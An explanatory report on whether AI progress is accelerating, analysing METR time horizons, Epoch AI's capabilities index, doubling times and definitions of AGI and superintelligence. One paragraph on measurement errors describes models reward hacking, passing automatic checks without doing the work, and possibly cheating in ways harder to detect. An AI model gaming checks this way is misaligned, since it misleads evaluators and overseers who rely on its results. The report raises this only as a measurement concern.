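# Is AI progress accelerating toward AGI and superintelligence?

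## What does it mean to say that AI progress is accelerating?

AI progress is the growth in what artificial intelligence systems can do. Most current debate concerns large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text and can then write, code, do mathematics and operate other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the frontier models, which are the most capable models at any given time. A common view is that these models are improving ever faster, that a short run of breakthroughs will take them to human-level ability and then far beyond it, and that a few companies or national programmes are responsible for the progress.

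The view that AI progress is accelerating toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence contains three claims. The first is that models are gaining ability faster than they used to. The second is that progress will soon reach AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and then superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best human experts at nearly all of it. The third is that this progress is concentrated in a short period and in few hands.

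Each can be true without the others. Progress could speed up for years and still hit a limit below AGI, or speed up only in fields like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AGI could also arrive soon without any speed-up. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the past decade's trends continue for ten more years, the computation available to AI, adjusted for better methods, will grow ten-billion-fold. If that is enough for AGI, acceleration isn't necessary. Concentration can also occur without rapid progress, as in the market for large airliners, which two firms dominate although airliners improve slowly.

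Progress can also be concentrated in a few companies without happening over a short period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes 25 days in late 2025 in which xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that briefly held the top positions on capability tests. Only four companies were involved, but the 25 days cover only the releases, and the research behind the models took much longer.

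### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the network, which predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. Predicting well requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, so the network learns these as a by-product.

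Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model tries tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the successes. Developers began using RL seriously for reasoning only recently. *AI in 2025*, a review from the research organisation FAR.AI, dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. This training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

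Developers can use more computation while a model is answering, as well as during training. Letting the model work longer or make many attempts in parallel often produces a better answer from the same parameters. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report describes improvement as shifting towards refinements made after initial training. Scores can therefore jump because of gains at one stage alone, even if pretraining is improving no faster than before.

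### The inputs to progress

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train one model, is the most tangible input. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which reach the same capability with less compute. It requires both researchers and experiment compute, which they use to test ideas in trial runs before a final training run.

Any claim that AI is speeding up research depends heavily on how labour and experiments combine. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, uses a simple model in which the two count equally. Without extra computers for experiments, a company in this model needs four times the labour to improve its methods twice as fast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical forecast of AI development, further divides labour into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing directions,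 selecting experiments and learning from their results. In that model, once a shortage of experiment compute starts to limit progress, better coding helps less and less, and better taste becomes the main source of speed because it gets more out of each experiment.

Researchers combine hardware and methods in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it trains a new model with 400 units, using better methods that need only a third as much compute to reach any given result. The old methods would have needed 1,200 units to produce the new model, so effective compute has grown twelvefold, while training compute has grown fourfold.

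Those invented numbers are close to real estimates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, investment grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. The figure for algorithms is the least certain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50, and includes gains from better training data. With 10 in place of 3, effective compute would grow almost fortyfold a year.

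Effective compute is still an input, and nobody has a reliable way to convert it into ability. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, tenfold growth in compute every year produces only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold every year. Genewein and colleagues treat both as possible, along with anything in between.

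### Exponential growth and the four shapes of progress

In the sense used here, AI progress accelerates when the doubling time of whatever is being measured gets shorter. Steady exponential growth does not count, although people often say that AI is "improving exponentially" to mean that it is accelerating. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. For example, a model might complete one-hour tasks, and its successors in the following years might manage 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. On an ordinary chart the curve gets steeper, because each year adds more hours than the last. On a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same height, the same record is a straight line, because the doubling time stays at one year. If the doubling time shrank, the line would bend upwards.

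With that settled, a record of progress can take four basic shapes. The table shows invented task lengths, in hours, for each.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Doublings in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| One-off step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| Faster steady rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 |
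| Rate that keeps rising | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 128 | 2,048 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Through year 3, the data are identical whether progress made a one-off jump, moved to a faster steady rate or began to speed up continuously. Two years later, the AI model in one of these scenarios can handle a week and a half of work, while the model in another can handle a full working year.

If progress is steady, a forecaster can extend the trend to predict when AI will reach a milestone. That date may be soon, but it stays the same as time passes. A one-off jump brings every later milestone forward by a fixed amount, one year in the table, and progress then returns to its old pace until someone finds another breakthrough of the same size. A switch to a faster steady rate shortens the remaining wait in proportion, so doubling the rate means a goal that was ten years away is now five years away.

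If the rate of progress keeps rising, each equal advance takes less time than the one before, and a small error in estimating the rise can shift a forecast by years. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate increases with the quantity that is growing. In theory, that quantity reaches infinity on a finite date. Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems run into frictions first and growth flattens into an S-curve, but they add that nobody knows where those frictions would set in once AI does the research on AI. That feedback loop, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 as an intelligence explosion, is the usual reason for expecting the rate to rise.

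A faster but steady rate of progress is hard to sustain because researchers who make discoveries faster also use up the easy ones faster. As Cotra explains, the help they get from AI therefore has to keep growing just to maintain that rate, unless compute also starts growing faster. For this reason, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* separates the initial speed-up that automated research would bring from the question of whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards, which even a well-measured doubling of pace would not settle.

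The shapes are hard to tell apart in real data because, as the table suggests, they differ most in the future, where there is no data yet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight candidate curves, from a constant rate to a hyperbola, to the early part of a record and checks how well each predicts the months that follow. One candidate combines a step with a steeper slope, since a new kind of model can bring both at once. Where a measure showed a speed-up, several of the upward-bending curves predicted well, and the analysts could not determine a growth rate.

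A more basic problem is that capability has no agreed unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares this to measuring heat before there was a proper temperature scale. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, and the same progress can look like a gentle straight line or an explosion depending on the scale of the vertical axis. Lewis notes that if ability rose in direct proportion to task length in hours, the update from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

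This objection weakens the claim that the rate keeps rising more than the claim that the trend broke sharply. Stretching the axis can turn any smooth rising curve into a straight line, so whether the rate keeps rising depends on the scale. But if the speed doubles at a certain date, it doubles at that date on every smoothly related scale, because the stretching is the same just before the break and just after it. The usual practice is to choose a scale on which past progress was straight and then look for bends, which is why Epoch AI takes the logarithm of task lengths. Lewis raises another problem that no choice of scale can fix. People design tests to separate the models available at the time, so a change in the tests can be mistaken for a change in the models.

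### AGI, superintelligence and the milestones between them

Claims that AI is approaching AGI depend on how AGI is defined. Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, while OpenAI's founding charter refers to most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the psychology of human intelligence to give models a percentage score across ten mental abilities. Sarma and colleagues, who collect these and other definitions, report scores on this measure of 27 percent for GPT-4 and 57 percent for GPT-5. A model could meet one of these definitions years before it meets another.

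Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. Genewein and colleagues define it as AI that would reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The AI Futures Project uses individuals as its benchmark. It requires the gap between the AI and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

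Because "AGI" is so loosely defined, the AI Futures Project mostly forecasts narrower milestones, two of which come up constantly in the debate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The project's formal definition ties this to research taste and limits the SAR to 1 percent of the company's compute. The second, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The project's test for it is whether the system could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

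A SAR could exist without being able to do a lawyer's or an architect's job. It matters because it could speed up the research that leads to TED-AI, though how much is disputed. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stalls until more compute is available. Substituting one term for the other can therefore change a forecast by years, and some writers do this. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a widely read commentary, counts both SAR and TED-AI as forms of superintelligence, though neither has to meet the Google DeepMind definition. Even forecasters who expect to get quickly from one to the other distinguish between them. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, but they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028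 at only 35 to 65 percent.

The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The gap is 69 years, although a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. This may be partly because the question about occupations leads people to consider adoption as well as ability. Sarma and colleagues recommend giving separate dates for when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Software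 can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

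## Are AI systems completing longer tasks at a faster rate?

The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time nearer four months. Most of that speed-up looks real for software tasks with checkable results, but its size is uncertain because it depends on which tasks METR uses and on rough guesses about how long the longest ones take people.

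Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of them. One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four files is a list of computer commands, takes three seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

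The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of one times four. A single slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average.

The researchers then give the same tasks to AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a command line. Each agent tries each task about eight times, and a program scores the attempts. If a task is scored on a scale, an attempt passes when it reaches a level that people reached. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so the researchers give less weight to each task in a large group of variants.

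Success falls as tasks get longer, and the last step is to fit a smooth curve to that decline. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that runs between 0 and 100 percent:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the model's time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers choose the h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half.

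Suppose that h is 120 minutes and β is 0.6. A 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is 2 and the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or 77 percent. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the chance drops to 23 percent. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Here it is 24 minutes, a fifth of the 120-minute horizon.

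Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. Part of the reason is that a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake that the model can't recover from. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the term *half-life* for this idea. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon.

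The measured gap is wider because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate reaches 80 percent only at shorter lengths, where there are few tasks it always fails. Many users would want 99 percent reliability, but METR doesn't report a figure for that because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

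### Doubling times from 2019 to 2026

In the original data, time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent range of 166 to 240. They already saw signs of a faster pace, as the result for o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). In August 2025, the AI researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

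In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The old tasks gave 165 days for the same period and mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper.

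In February 2026, METR published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the estimate as about 12 hours. If the correction accounts for the whole difference, it removed about five weeks of progress at the January pace, which hardly changes a trend measured over three years.

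By then the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. On 20 November, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer tasks and some tests of judgement that no program can score. A news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

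| Estimate | Doubling time | 95 percent range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | none given | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal | about 110 days | none given | 10 times |

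The evidence that the pace is still rising is weak. The usual headline figures for the doubling time fall from seven months to 4.3 and then 3.6, but the last of these, November's figure of about 110 days, is within January's range for models since 2023 and longer than January's figure for models since 2024. The estimates also use different sets of tasks. They fit a change to a faster, steady rate around 2023 or 2024 at least as well as a rate that keeps rising. METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbola, which would indicate runaway growth, but that test only covered models released by March 2025. Epoch AI has since run a more formal test for a break in the trend, using the time horizon and three other measures.

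The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The figures below are METR's from January, before the correction, except the Opus 4.6 figure, which is Cotra's from March.

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
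| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The top of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to over a year of progress even at the faster pace. The range is so wide because the model failed too few tasks to determine the upper end of the curve precisely. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

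On the November suite of longer tasks, the best models can complete work that takes people about a working week. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models and credits the figure to the news site The Information, but gives no range for it. The figure is rough because most of the human times in the suite are estimates.

### Errors that shift the level but not the trend

A doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons, so if every horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole line on METR's chart is too high but its slope is unaffected. Several of the best-known criticisms of the chart describe this kind of error. They are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of someone's job, but they can't explain a change in how fast horizons are growing.

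The choice of people to time is one example. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested some real repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon might therefore correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the code.

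METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* emphasizes that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half of the tasks, which is arguably the half that matters for real jobs. This is a fair objection to the headline horizons, but success rates rose at a similar pace on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

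A recent reanalysis found that errors in the human times affect the estimated time horizons much more than their doubling time. METR treats each task's length as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

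### Errors that could create a false acceleration

Errors distort the evidence for acceleration when they grow or shrink with task length, because newer models are tested on longer tasks. The most serious concern is the accuracy of the human completion times. In the January version, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. If people overestimate how long these tasks take, the newest models' time horizons will be too long while older models' horizons will be unaffected, making steady progress look like acceleration.

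Something similar may already have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of repairs to real software. Its makers estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on these tasks, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the estimates were too short, especially for the easier problems, which would exaggerate the range of task lengths and therefore the growth rate.

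For errors in task times to explain the whole speed-up, the times for tasks of several hours would have to be nearly four times too long relative to those for tasks of a few minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. At one doubling every seven months, the best model of November 2025 should have reached about an hour and a half, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours. On METR's older set of tasks, the same calculation requires an error of only about a factor of two, which is easy to imagine. A fourfold error is harder to believe, since METR has measured times for most of its tasks below eight hours. The November tasks are much less protected against such an error, because most of their times are estimates.

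The bias could also make the measured trend slower than the true one. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but does not have the data to check. More skilled people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, found a different problem with METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they dropped that assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold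 gains.

Models improving at a constant underlying rate would seem to improve faster as their horizons passed through that easy stretch. The best models passed through it between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly when the trend seemed to speed up, so this effect could explain some of the apparent break in 2024.

The easy stretch can't explain the later growth, though. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 1 hour to about 12 within a year, entirely above that stretch, doubling every three to four months. Even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 would mean a doubling in under five months. This is the best reason to think the acceleration on METR's tasks is real. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

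Using a 50 percent success threshold may exaggerate the gain a little. In the original study, the horizons at 50 and 80 percent grew at almost the same rate. But in the estimates published in February 2026, before the correction, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50 percent and only 63 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio between the two was nearly 14, compared with the usual four to six. Since GPT-4, the 50 percent horizon had grown more than 200-fold, while the 80 percent horizon, which requires more reliability, had grown about 100-fold.

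Another possible source of error is that models sometimes cheat by passing the automatic check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and then several people review them and decide whether to change the score. Any cheating they miss counts as success. If newer models cheat in ways that are harder to detect, the most recent results would be too high, and missed cheating on only a handful of long tasks would be enough to change the estimate.

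As horizons reach weeks, task length becomes a less reliable guide to difficulty. Cotra points out that a month-long software project breaks fairly naturally into parts that different people can work on, whereas a one-hour debugging job can't be usefully divided. If a long project is mostly a bundle of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might suddenly be able to do a year's, with no comparable gain in ability. METR tries to exclude obvious bundles, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Cotra thinks splitting up projects probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Still, a sharp upward bend in the trend at horizons of several weeks would be weaker evidence of acceleration than the same bend at a few hours.

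Even a perfect measurement on these tasks would cover only one kind of work, because nearly all of them are technical and a program can score every task in the original suite. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that reinforcement learning works best under these conditions, so a shift towards that kind of training could speed up progress here more than elsewhere. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with longer horizons in some and shorter horizons in others.

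Data from inside the AI companies suggests less progress on long tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work with AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general index of benchmark scores instead of using measured ones, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Much of the rest could be a difference in level rather than in growth rate, like the difference between contractors and maintainers. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This finding covers only four months at one company, but it is the most direct evidence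 so far that the speed-up on METR's tasks may be larger than the speed-up in everyday research work.

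## Do broader measures of capability show the same speed-up?

Broader measures mostly show the same speed-up. METR's time horizons cover software work, but an index that combines scores from many kinds of test also began rising about twice as fast in 2024. It then rose at a steady rate until at least the summer of 2026. It is less certain how general the speed-up is, because the tests lean towards mathematics and programming. The trend in how accurately models predict text, a measure that involves no test questions, changed at a different date.

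### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks scored out of 100, and it is useful only while models get some right and some wrong. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, is a typical example. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model couldn't score much above 93 percent. With so little room left for improvement, MMLU scores since 2023 make it look as if progress has almost stopped.

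Models have improved faster on newer and much harder tests. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, which covers many disciplines, in January 2025, when the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools, so the comparison isn't exact. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent in October.

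A rise from 8 to 74 percent in 22 months is fast, but it doesn't show that progress sped up. Scores on any test climb steeply while models pass through its range of difficulty, and change slowly near the bottom and top of the scale. If a test's questions are all about equally hard, scores will rise from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent quickly, even if models are improving slowly.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

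Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around this by linking old and new benchmarks. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who have taken different exams. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark, as a fraction of the maximum, is:

score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is one half.

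Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a discrimination of 0.1. Under the formula, a model with an ability of 130 scores 27 percent, and models at 140, 150 and 160 score 50, 73 and 88 percent. The first two ten-point gains in ability each add 23 percentage points to the score, but the third adds only 15. If the discrimination were 0.3, the model at 130 would score 5 percent and the model at 150 would score 95, so the benchmark would barely distinguish between models outside that range.

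METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability. METR measures difficulty by timing people. Epoch AI has no such outside information, so it estimates every ability, difficulty and discrimination together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Most models have taken only some of the tests, but the overlaps still connect them. For example, if models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results allow a comparison of A with C.

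The numbers on the scale are a convention. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 160 doesn't mean "twice as capable as 80". On an earlier version of the scale, Epoch AI estimated that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year.

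### The size and date of the 2024 break

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace by fitting a line with a single bend to the 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

Those figures are rough because they rest on only 17 points. When the analysts repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, the 90 percent intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The bent line scored better than a straight one in 80 or 90 percent of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra parameters.

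That entire date range falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This is probably because the method forces the two parts of the line to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, the line would have to get steeper before the jump to reach the higher scores.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, drops that requirement and fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The record for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the record for other models by 6. In September 2024 the two lines are nearly five points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The data therefore show both a one-time jump and a faster steady rate, but not what caused them.

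Since then, the record has stayed close to the line for reasoning models.

| Record-setting model | Release | ECI score | 90 percent range | Score on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 155.0 |
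| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 162.0 |

If the rate had kept rising, the newest models should be further and further above the line. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it, but o1 had already been 1.7 points above at the start. None of the listed models from July and August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5. The data end before the strongest models of the autumn, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

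The overall record has risen steadily, but progress has differed between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in comments that the 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models then held the record for some time. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. The industry as a whole has therefore not doubled its pace twice. But if Anthropic stayed in the lead and kept up its recent rate, the overall record would start to rise faster too.

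### Testing for a rate that keeps rising

The April 2026 study by Epoch AI is the most careful attempt to determine the shape of the speed-up. Besides the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, it uses two indices that the analysts built with the same kind of formula. One combines several mathematics benchmarks, from school competition problems to the research-level FrontierMath. The other comes from WeirdML V2, in which models have five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools.

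The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is time and the other letters are constants that the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | u + vt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | u + vt, fitted separately to reasoning models and others | Constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | u + vt, with a possible change of slope | Changes once or not at all |
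| Log-augmented line | u + t(v + w ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | u + vt + wt² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | u + v(t + s)ⁿ, with n above 1 | Rises, at a pace that depends on n |
| Exponential | u + ve^(wt) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | u + v/(s − t) | Becomes infinite at time s |

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so the analysts judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on the following six months. They then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the record. They ran the test on four versions of each dataset, including one that filled in the days between releases so that several launches close together wouldn't look like faster progress.

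On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. These two lines beat the other upward-bending curves by so little that leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the record, could change which predicted best. On WeirdML V2, one straight line with no speed-up predicted best.

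The WeirdML result could mean that the speed-up is narrow. Reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools, whereas the other three measures contain many mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

We can't yet tell from the ECI whether progress has settled at a faster steady rate or is still speeding up, because both would have produced similar scores so far. Suppose that between September 2024 and June 2026 the true rate rose smoothly from 11 to 17 points a year, instead of staying at 14. The two paths would start and end at the same scores and never be more than 1.3 points apart in between, while the uncertainty on a single model's score is about three points either way. If both trends continued for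 another two years, the paths would be 13 points apart, almost a year of progress at the current rate. More data will eventually show which path is right, but the scores so far give forecasters little basis for choosing between them.

### Could changes in the tests have produced the break?

The spacing between ECI scores depends on the assumed shape of σ, which makes a rise from 50 to 73 percent count as the same gain as a rise from 73 to 88 percent. A different S-shaped curve could fit the benchmark scores about as well but space the models differently. That would hardly change the order of the models, but it could affect claims about acceleration, which depend on the spacing.

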